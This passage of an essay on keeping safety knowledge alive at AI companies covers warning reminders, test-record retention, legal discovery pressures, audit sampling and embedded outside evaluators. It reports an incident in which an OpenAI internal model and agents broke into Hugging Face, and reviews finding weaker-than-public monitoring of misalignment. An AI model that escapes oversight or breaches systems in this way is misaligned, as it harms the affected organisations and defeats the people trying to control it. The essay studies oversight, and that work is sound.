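| Example above | 95% | 54% | 13.5 months |
| TriStar (Benkard) | 96% | 61% | 17 months |

The shipyard figure may be much too pessimistic. Peter Thompson re-examined the Liberty ships in 2007 and found considerably slower forgetting. All these studies also concern factories that made the same product repeatedly, and nobody appears to have estimated λ for an AI safety team.

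The equation describes fading skill better than a lost warning, since people either know that 40 test questions leaked or they don't. If only two people know, and each independently has a 5% chance of leaving every month, there is an even chance that both will have left after two years.

People who stay can also stop paying attention to safety. In a 2015 study of drug companies, Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler found that companies focused on safety after a serious error but later turned to other things, so they swung between learning and forgetting. Polidoro applied the idea to NASA in a 2016 opinion article, *On Challenger anniversary we need to remember lessons*, writing that a quiet period can shift attention to costs and schedules. In a version published in the Star-Telegram, he adds that outside pressure to put safety first also fades, and mentions BP, which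 had a fatal refinery explosion in 2005 and another major accident a few years later.

If that pattern also holds at AI developers, OpenAI's staff will be unusually careful in late 2026, and the greater danger will come after a year or two without a public incident. The company should therefore set up its reminders now, while employees still want them.

### Attaching a warning to an event

In July 2027, a product manager at the fictional company proposes a feature that runs each request 100 times and shows the user every answer. She has never heard of the biology test, so she has no reason to search for warnings about it.

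Suppose the model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question in 2% of attempts. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The lead biology tester warned about this danger in 2026. The best place for her warning is the form that the product manager has to complete before launching a feature. The form could include a question about whether the feature lets users make more attempts. If the product manager answers yes, the software would show her the original warning and request a written answer from the research group's manager.

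The company could keep a short list of such events:

| Event | Where the reminder appears | What it contains | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature lets users make more attempts | Product launch form | The lead tester's warning about repeated attempts | Research group manager |
| Someone changes the 60% alarm threshold in the code | Code review, which can't finish without an answer | The decision record and the warning about leaked questions | Research group manager |
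| Staff open a security incident during a test | Incident form | All alerts and staff reports about the same model or server from the past 90 days | Security manager |
| The company abolishes or renames a post | Personnel system | Every open warning that belongs to the post | The executive who ordered the change |

A 90-day search like the one in the third row, run on 5 July, would have covered both the June alert and the May observation if OpenAI's staff had filed them under the same model or server.

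Like the decision record, the list names posts rather than people. The last row covers posts that the company abolishes. Their warnings should pass to the manager one level up, who keeps them until someone else accepts them.

Because nobody can predict every event that should bring back a warning, a language model could also compare new proposals with old warnings and point out similarities. It would miss some, so the company shouldn't rely on it for events the company can predict.

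Too many reminders would be nearly as bad as none. At the time of the Columbia accident, NASA had 3,233 waivers for shuttle parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. More than 36% of them had gone ten years without a review. Reviewing every waiver annually would have meant about 62 reviews a week, and staff would probably have started approving them without much thought.

The owner of a warning should be able to narrow the event that triggers it or close it with a written reason. If a reminder has appeared ten times without changing a decision, the trigger is probably too broad. Closed warnings should stay searchable in case the reason for closing one turns out to be wrong.

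### Keeping what is needed to repeat a test

Someone who reopens a warning will often want to repeat the test behind it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR argued after the break-in that independent investigators should be able to run every model involved, reproduce its behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. A company's own staff need much the same access a few years later, when some of the people they would like to interview have left.

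For the biology test, the company should keep:

- the exact version of the model, with a note of which safeguards were switched off
- the questions, answers and prompts, including any spelling mistakes
- the code that ran and scored the test, and the other software it needs
- the settings, such as the time limit and the number of attempts
- any AI model that graded the answers
- the full transcripts as well as the scores

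The grading model is easy to overlook. If a stricter grader replaces it, the same answers might score 50% instead of 54%, and someone taking over the work could mistake the difference for a change in the model being tested.

Storing a model is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter. Keeping it for ten years would cost $6,000, assuming a price of $25 per terabyte per month. Keeping software and chips that can still run it may cost more.

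The stronger objection to keeping old models is security. An old model without safeguards could be valuable to a thief, and a company that keeps every version has more to protect. It could instead keep only the models involved in a release decision, an incident or an unresolved warning, and store them offline. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Investigators can still use them to check proposed explanations if OpenAI doesn't delete them.

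### What the law makes companies keep

| Rule | What the company must keep | For how long | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Up-to-date technical documentation | No period stated | Applies to new models since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 54 | A copy held by a foreign developer's representative in the EU | Ten years after the model goes on the market | The same |
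| EU code of practice | Descriptions of safety tests and safeguards | At least ten years after the model goes on the market | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice | Records of serious incidents | At least five years | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Complete versions of published safety documents that the company has redacted | Five years | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Apparently the same as SB 53 | Five years | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

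The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. But the AI Act mostly requires descriptions, such as the design reasons that Annex XI covers. A company could comply fully and still delete the model and code it would need to repeat a test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code of practice, which is one way for companies to show that they comply with the act, but Meta refused.

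Article 55 of the AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to document and report serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* pointed out that this duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and that the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal one OpenAI never released. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the duty might apply to that model. The gap for unreleased models still matters because companies often learn the most about a danger before they release anything.

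The New York legislature originally passed a stricter rule, which would have been more useful to a future safety team than anything in the table. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version appears to have dropped this requirement.

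None of these laws requires anyone to consult a record before making a decision, so the reminders have to come from the company itself.

### The fear of creating evidence

A written warning may also become the most damaging evidence in a lawsuit if someone is later harmed, because it shows that the company knew of the danger. Staff know this, and some companies have encouraged them to write less.

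Google let employees use chats that disappeared after 24 hours. When the games company Epic sued over Google's app store, Google let each employee decide which chats to save. Judge James Donato ruled in March 2023 that Google had failed to preserve evidence and had meant to keep it out of the case. He later told the jurors they could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and they decided for Epic.

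In August 2024 a second judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search. He didn't punish Google for deleting chats, but he was "taken aback by the lengths" to which it had gone to avoid a paper trail. Leonie Brinkema, who ruled against Google over its advertising business in April 2025, also criticised the deletions without imposing a penalty. Google said it took its duties seriously and had handed over millions of documents.

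The rulings make it riskier for a company to delete messages once it expects a lawsuit, but they don't require anyone to write them. If a tester only mentions her worry in a corridor, there is no record to preserve. Lawyers who want to protect the company in court may therefore prefer that staff talk rather than write, which would leave the tester's successor with no record of her warning.

In September 2025, current and former Meta employees gave documents to Congress and alleged that the company's lawyers had screened, changed or blocked studies of sensitive subjects, including research on children who use virtual reality. They also said lawyers had advised researchers to write vaguely or to involve a lawyer, so that the company could claim the results were confidential legal advice. Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, said his superiors had ordered the deletion of evidence from an interview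 in which a teenager described adults sexually propositioning his younger brother.

Meta denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said that critics had stitched together a few examples to fit a false story, and that Meta had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in virtual reality since 2022. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can approve many studies and still have lawyers remove the most embarrassing results.

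Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents after the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Next Web. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that Alabama's attorney general then sent a subpoena. These demands may preserve the notes from May and June for OpenAI's future staff as well as for the states. They may also make employees more careful about what they write, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

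A company can reduce the fear without hiding anything. It can set its safety channels to save every message automatically, so no employee has to decide what to delete. Lawyers can comment on a warning, but the author's original should stay in the file. Managers should answer warnings, because a reasoned reply is easier to defend in court than silence.

In American hospitals, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps certain internal safety reports out of most lawsuits, while leaving patients' ordinary medical records available. A similar law for AI companies might encourage franker warnings. But it would also make it harder for people harmed by a model to prove that its developer knew of the danger, so it should protect only the warning and not the test results behind it.

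Even without a new law, the biology tester can choose words that help her successor and give a hostile lawyer less to use against the company. She could write that the test allows three attempts while a user can make hundreds, and attach the results. She doesn't need to add that the company is negligent, which is for a court to decide.

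## Testing whether the knowledge survived

By 2 August 2027, six months after the split, the invented company has 80 decision and warning records about its biology and cyber tests, but the count is little evidence of what anyone remembers. NASA had a database of lessons, yet most managers couldn't name one that had helped. The company needs to know whether the people now in charge can find an old decision, explain why their predecessors made it and say what would justify reversing it.

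The simplest way to find out is to ask them. The procedure below is a proposal, not an established practice at AI developers, and resembles the way accountants check a sample of invoices:

1. List every decision and warning, including closed ones.
2. Draw 20 with random numbers, so that nobody can pick easy ones.
3. Visit the current owner of each item without notice. Ask where the record is, what the reason was and what would overturn the decision. For a warning, ask how the company answered and what would reopen it.
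4. Allow ten minutes per item. Owners may search the files and use AI tools, as they would in their normal work, but must explain the reason in their own words.
5. Mark the answers against the record. An item passes only if all three answers are right.
6. Send five of the answers, without the marks, to a former member of the team and ask her to mark them too.

The former member can spot when someone has repeated a record's wording without understanding it, or when the record was wrong from the start. If she disagrees with two of the five marks, someone should mark all 20 again. Before she sees any answers, she should name five things her successors ought to know. If one of them isn't among the 80 records, she has found a gap that no sample of the records could reveal. The lead biology tester could do this even if she now works for a rival, as long as the company sends her only answers about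 decisions she already knew.

The questions take less than three and a half hours of the owners' time. They test knowledge of reasons but not skill, so someone should also repeat an old test on an old model. The lead tester's successor did this before the lead tester left.

### What 20 answers can support

Even if all 20 sampled items pass, the sample may have missed items that people have forgotten. If a share p of all items would pass, the chance that all 20 pass is p²⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.86. The company can therefore be 95% confident that at least about 86% of all items would pass.

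The figure drops quickly with each failure:

| Items passed out of 20 | Share of all items that would pass, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | At least 86% |
| 19 | At least 78% |
| 18 | At least 72% |
| 17 | At least 66% |

If 17 of 20 tested items pass, the best single estimate is that 85% of all the items would pass. But a company where only 66% would pass still has about a 5% chance of scoring 17 or better, so the result can't rule out that staff have lost track of a third of the items.

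These figures are for a very long list of items. If the list has only 80 items, a sample of 20 supports slightly stronger claims. If all 20 pass, the result supports the claim that at least 71 of the 80 (89%) would pass. If 17 pass, the minimum is 55 (69%).

A random sample is also a poor way to check one vital item, because any particular record has a three in four chance of being left out. Each time the company runs the test, it should ask about every item that could let a dangerous model through and report those results separately.

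The invented company scores 17. The manager of the research group changed jobs in May, and his replacement accounts for two of the failures. She finds the record for the 60% alarm threshold in two minutes and explains it correctly. But she says she would raise the threshold if the alarm kept going off, which the record warns against when questions may have leaked. She has also never heard of the warning about the 40 leaked questions, though she is now responsible for it. The company's personnel system didn't show it to her because it brings up old warnings only when someone abolishes or renames a post, and hers had kept its name.

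The third failure concerns a decision to drop a group of cyber tests. The owner finds the record, but it gives no reason.

The score alone would not have shown how these problems differ. The new manager needs a proper handover from her predecessor, who still works at the company, and the personnel system should also react when someone new takes over a post. For the cyber decision, somebody has to ask the old team or rerun the dropped tests.

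### Signs of failure between tests

The company might run the full test twice a year. In the meantime, it can look for warning signs:

| Sign | Where to look | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A warning has passed its deadline without a reply. | The warning records | The decider answered in conversation. |
| The owner has left or changed posts. | The staff directory | The new owner knows, but nobody updated the entry. |
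| Nobody has opened a record since the handover. | File logs | Nothing has happened that made it relevant. |
| Someone has dropped a rule without mentioning its reason. | Old and new versions of the rules and the test code | The reason was plainly out of date. |

The last sign is the most serious, because by then the company has already made a decision without using what it knew. It is also the only one outsiders can sometimes see, as when Adler noticed the testing commitment missing from OpenAI's revised framework. File logs are the least reliable, especially if an AI search tool opens every document each night. The company should count only the times a person opened a record or cited it in a decision.

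Managers may game any of these measures once their bonuses depend on them. The easiest way is to delete awkward records before the draw. Someone outside the company could make this harder by keeping a dated copy of the list of records.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders have recently gained much more access to frontier developers. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said embedded evaluators could check that it was keeping its safety commitments and find its blind spots.

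Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on the procedures and norms around a model. Apollo does this kind of evaluation, so it benefits if companies accept the argument. The argument is still sound for institutional memory, because testing a model can't show whether the staff know why an alarm is set at 60%.

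The most detailed public description of METR's terms with Anthropic is a Japanese article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice but pointed out that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. For example, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run.

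| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What it may see | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessors see, except customers' data, privileged legal advice and, usually, model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
| What it may publish | Its own analysis, without Anthropic's approval | Two reports, but nothing based on talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
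| What the company may redact | Information in agreed categories. Anthropic decides what falls into them. | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| What it may keep afterwards | Apparently not public | Apparently not public |
| What happens if its contact person leaves | Apparently not public | Apparently not public |

Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It isn't clear what these auditors may see, publish or keep. Anthropic wrote in September that there were no standards yet for what evaluators inside a company should have access to or how they should report their findings. Future standards could require companies to let an auditor draw the 20 items and mark the answers.

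Auditors will need something definite to check, such as whether a company still knows why it considered a model safe and what evidence it said would change its mind. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that AI companies don't make structured safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. She was writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where the science is young, and better records won't settle whether a model is safe.

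One evaluation has already worked a little like such a check. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, asked more than 70 follow-up questions over two months when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and Anthropic answered them. Someone at the company could evidently still explain the report, but they had time to prepare, and the questions concerned recent work by people who had probably not left.

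### Correcting Anthropic's record

Evaluators can also correct a record while the people who wrote it are still there. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

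In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had read the private version of the report and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

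Anthropic's sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2 and the measurement is very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's later estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. METR's review records the uncertainty, but a new employee who had only Anthropic's public sentence would probably assume that the company had been well below the threshold in August.

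An earlier correction was more clear-cut. In May, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic's February risk report had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR also judged that the report's evidence did not adequately show that the risk from automated research was very low, but accepted that conclusion because of newer evidence. Anyone who wants to reuse Anthropic's argument can now see that the survey adds little support.

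Correcting the reason behind a conclusion may help a successor most. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to 春夏冬's summary, they agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of safeguards or alignment training. If they are right, the conclusion no longer holds once a more capable model arrives. Someone who remembered only that the risk was low might wrongly credit the safeguards and rely on them for the next model.

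The reviewers had read examples of worrying behaviour that Anthropic left out of the public version, and came away thinking its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review under the older terms that applied to it, but the review was published without redactions.

### A second memory

An outside evaluator may retain knowledge that a company has lost, but the public will see only part of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

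Redactions matter less to the company's own future staff, who could read the full version if someone kept it and told them it existed. They could also ask the evaluators, but that knowledge could be lost too. METR's six people at Anthropic must not share their work there with the rest of METR, so if all six left, their colleagues couldn't supply the missing details. Apollo's team at OpenAI also has six people, and its pilot lasts only four months.

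The rule about conversations at OpenAI is a particular problem when staff leave. Suppose a tester tells Apollo that she never trusted a result, then resigns without writing this down. Apollo can publish her doubt only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

A contract could make evaluators a more dependable backup for the company's memory. It should require the company to keep the complete version of every evaluation for at least ten years and let its future safety staff read it. A second full copy at the evaluator's office would give thieves another target, so the evaluator could instead keep a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. The evaluator could then prove that a record had changed without holding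 the secrets in it.

The contract should also cover the contact person's departure. OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact, Korbak, in October 2026. Although METR agreed to further work with OpenAI the following month, outsiders can't tell whether anyone took over the questions he was handling.

The invented company's contract could name a post and a deputy as the evaluator's contacts, and require a replacement within two working days if either person leaves. Both sides would keep the same list of unanswered questions. The new contact would go through it with the evaluator in the first week, and the evaluator could still call the previous contact. If the company dismissed a contact for talking to the evaluator, it would have to tell the evaluator which rule it believed the contact had broken, so the next contact would know what to avoid.
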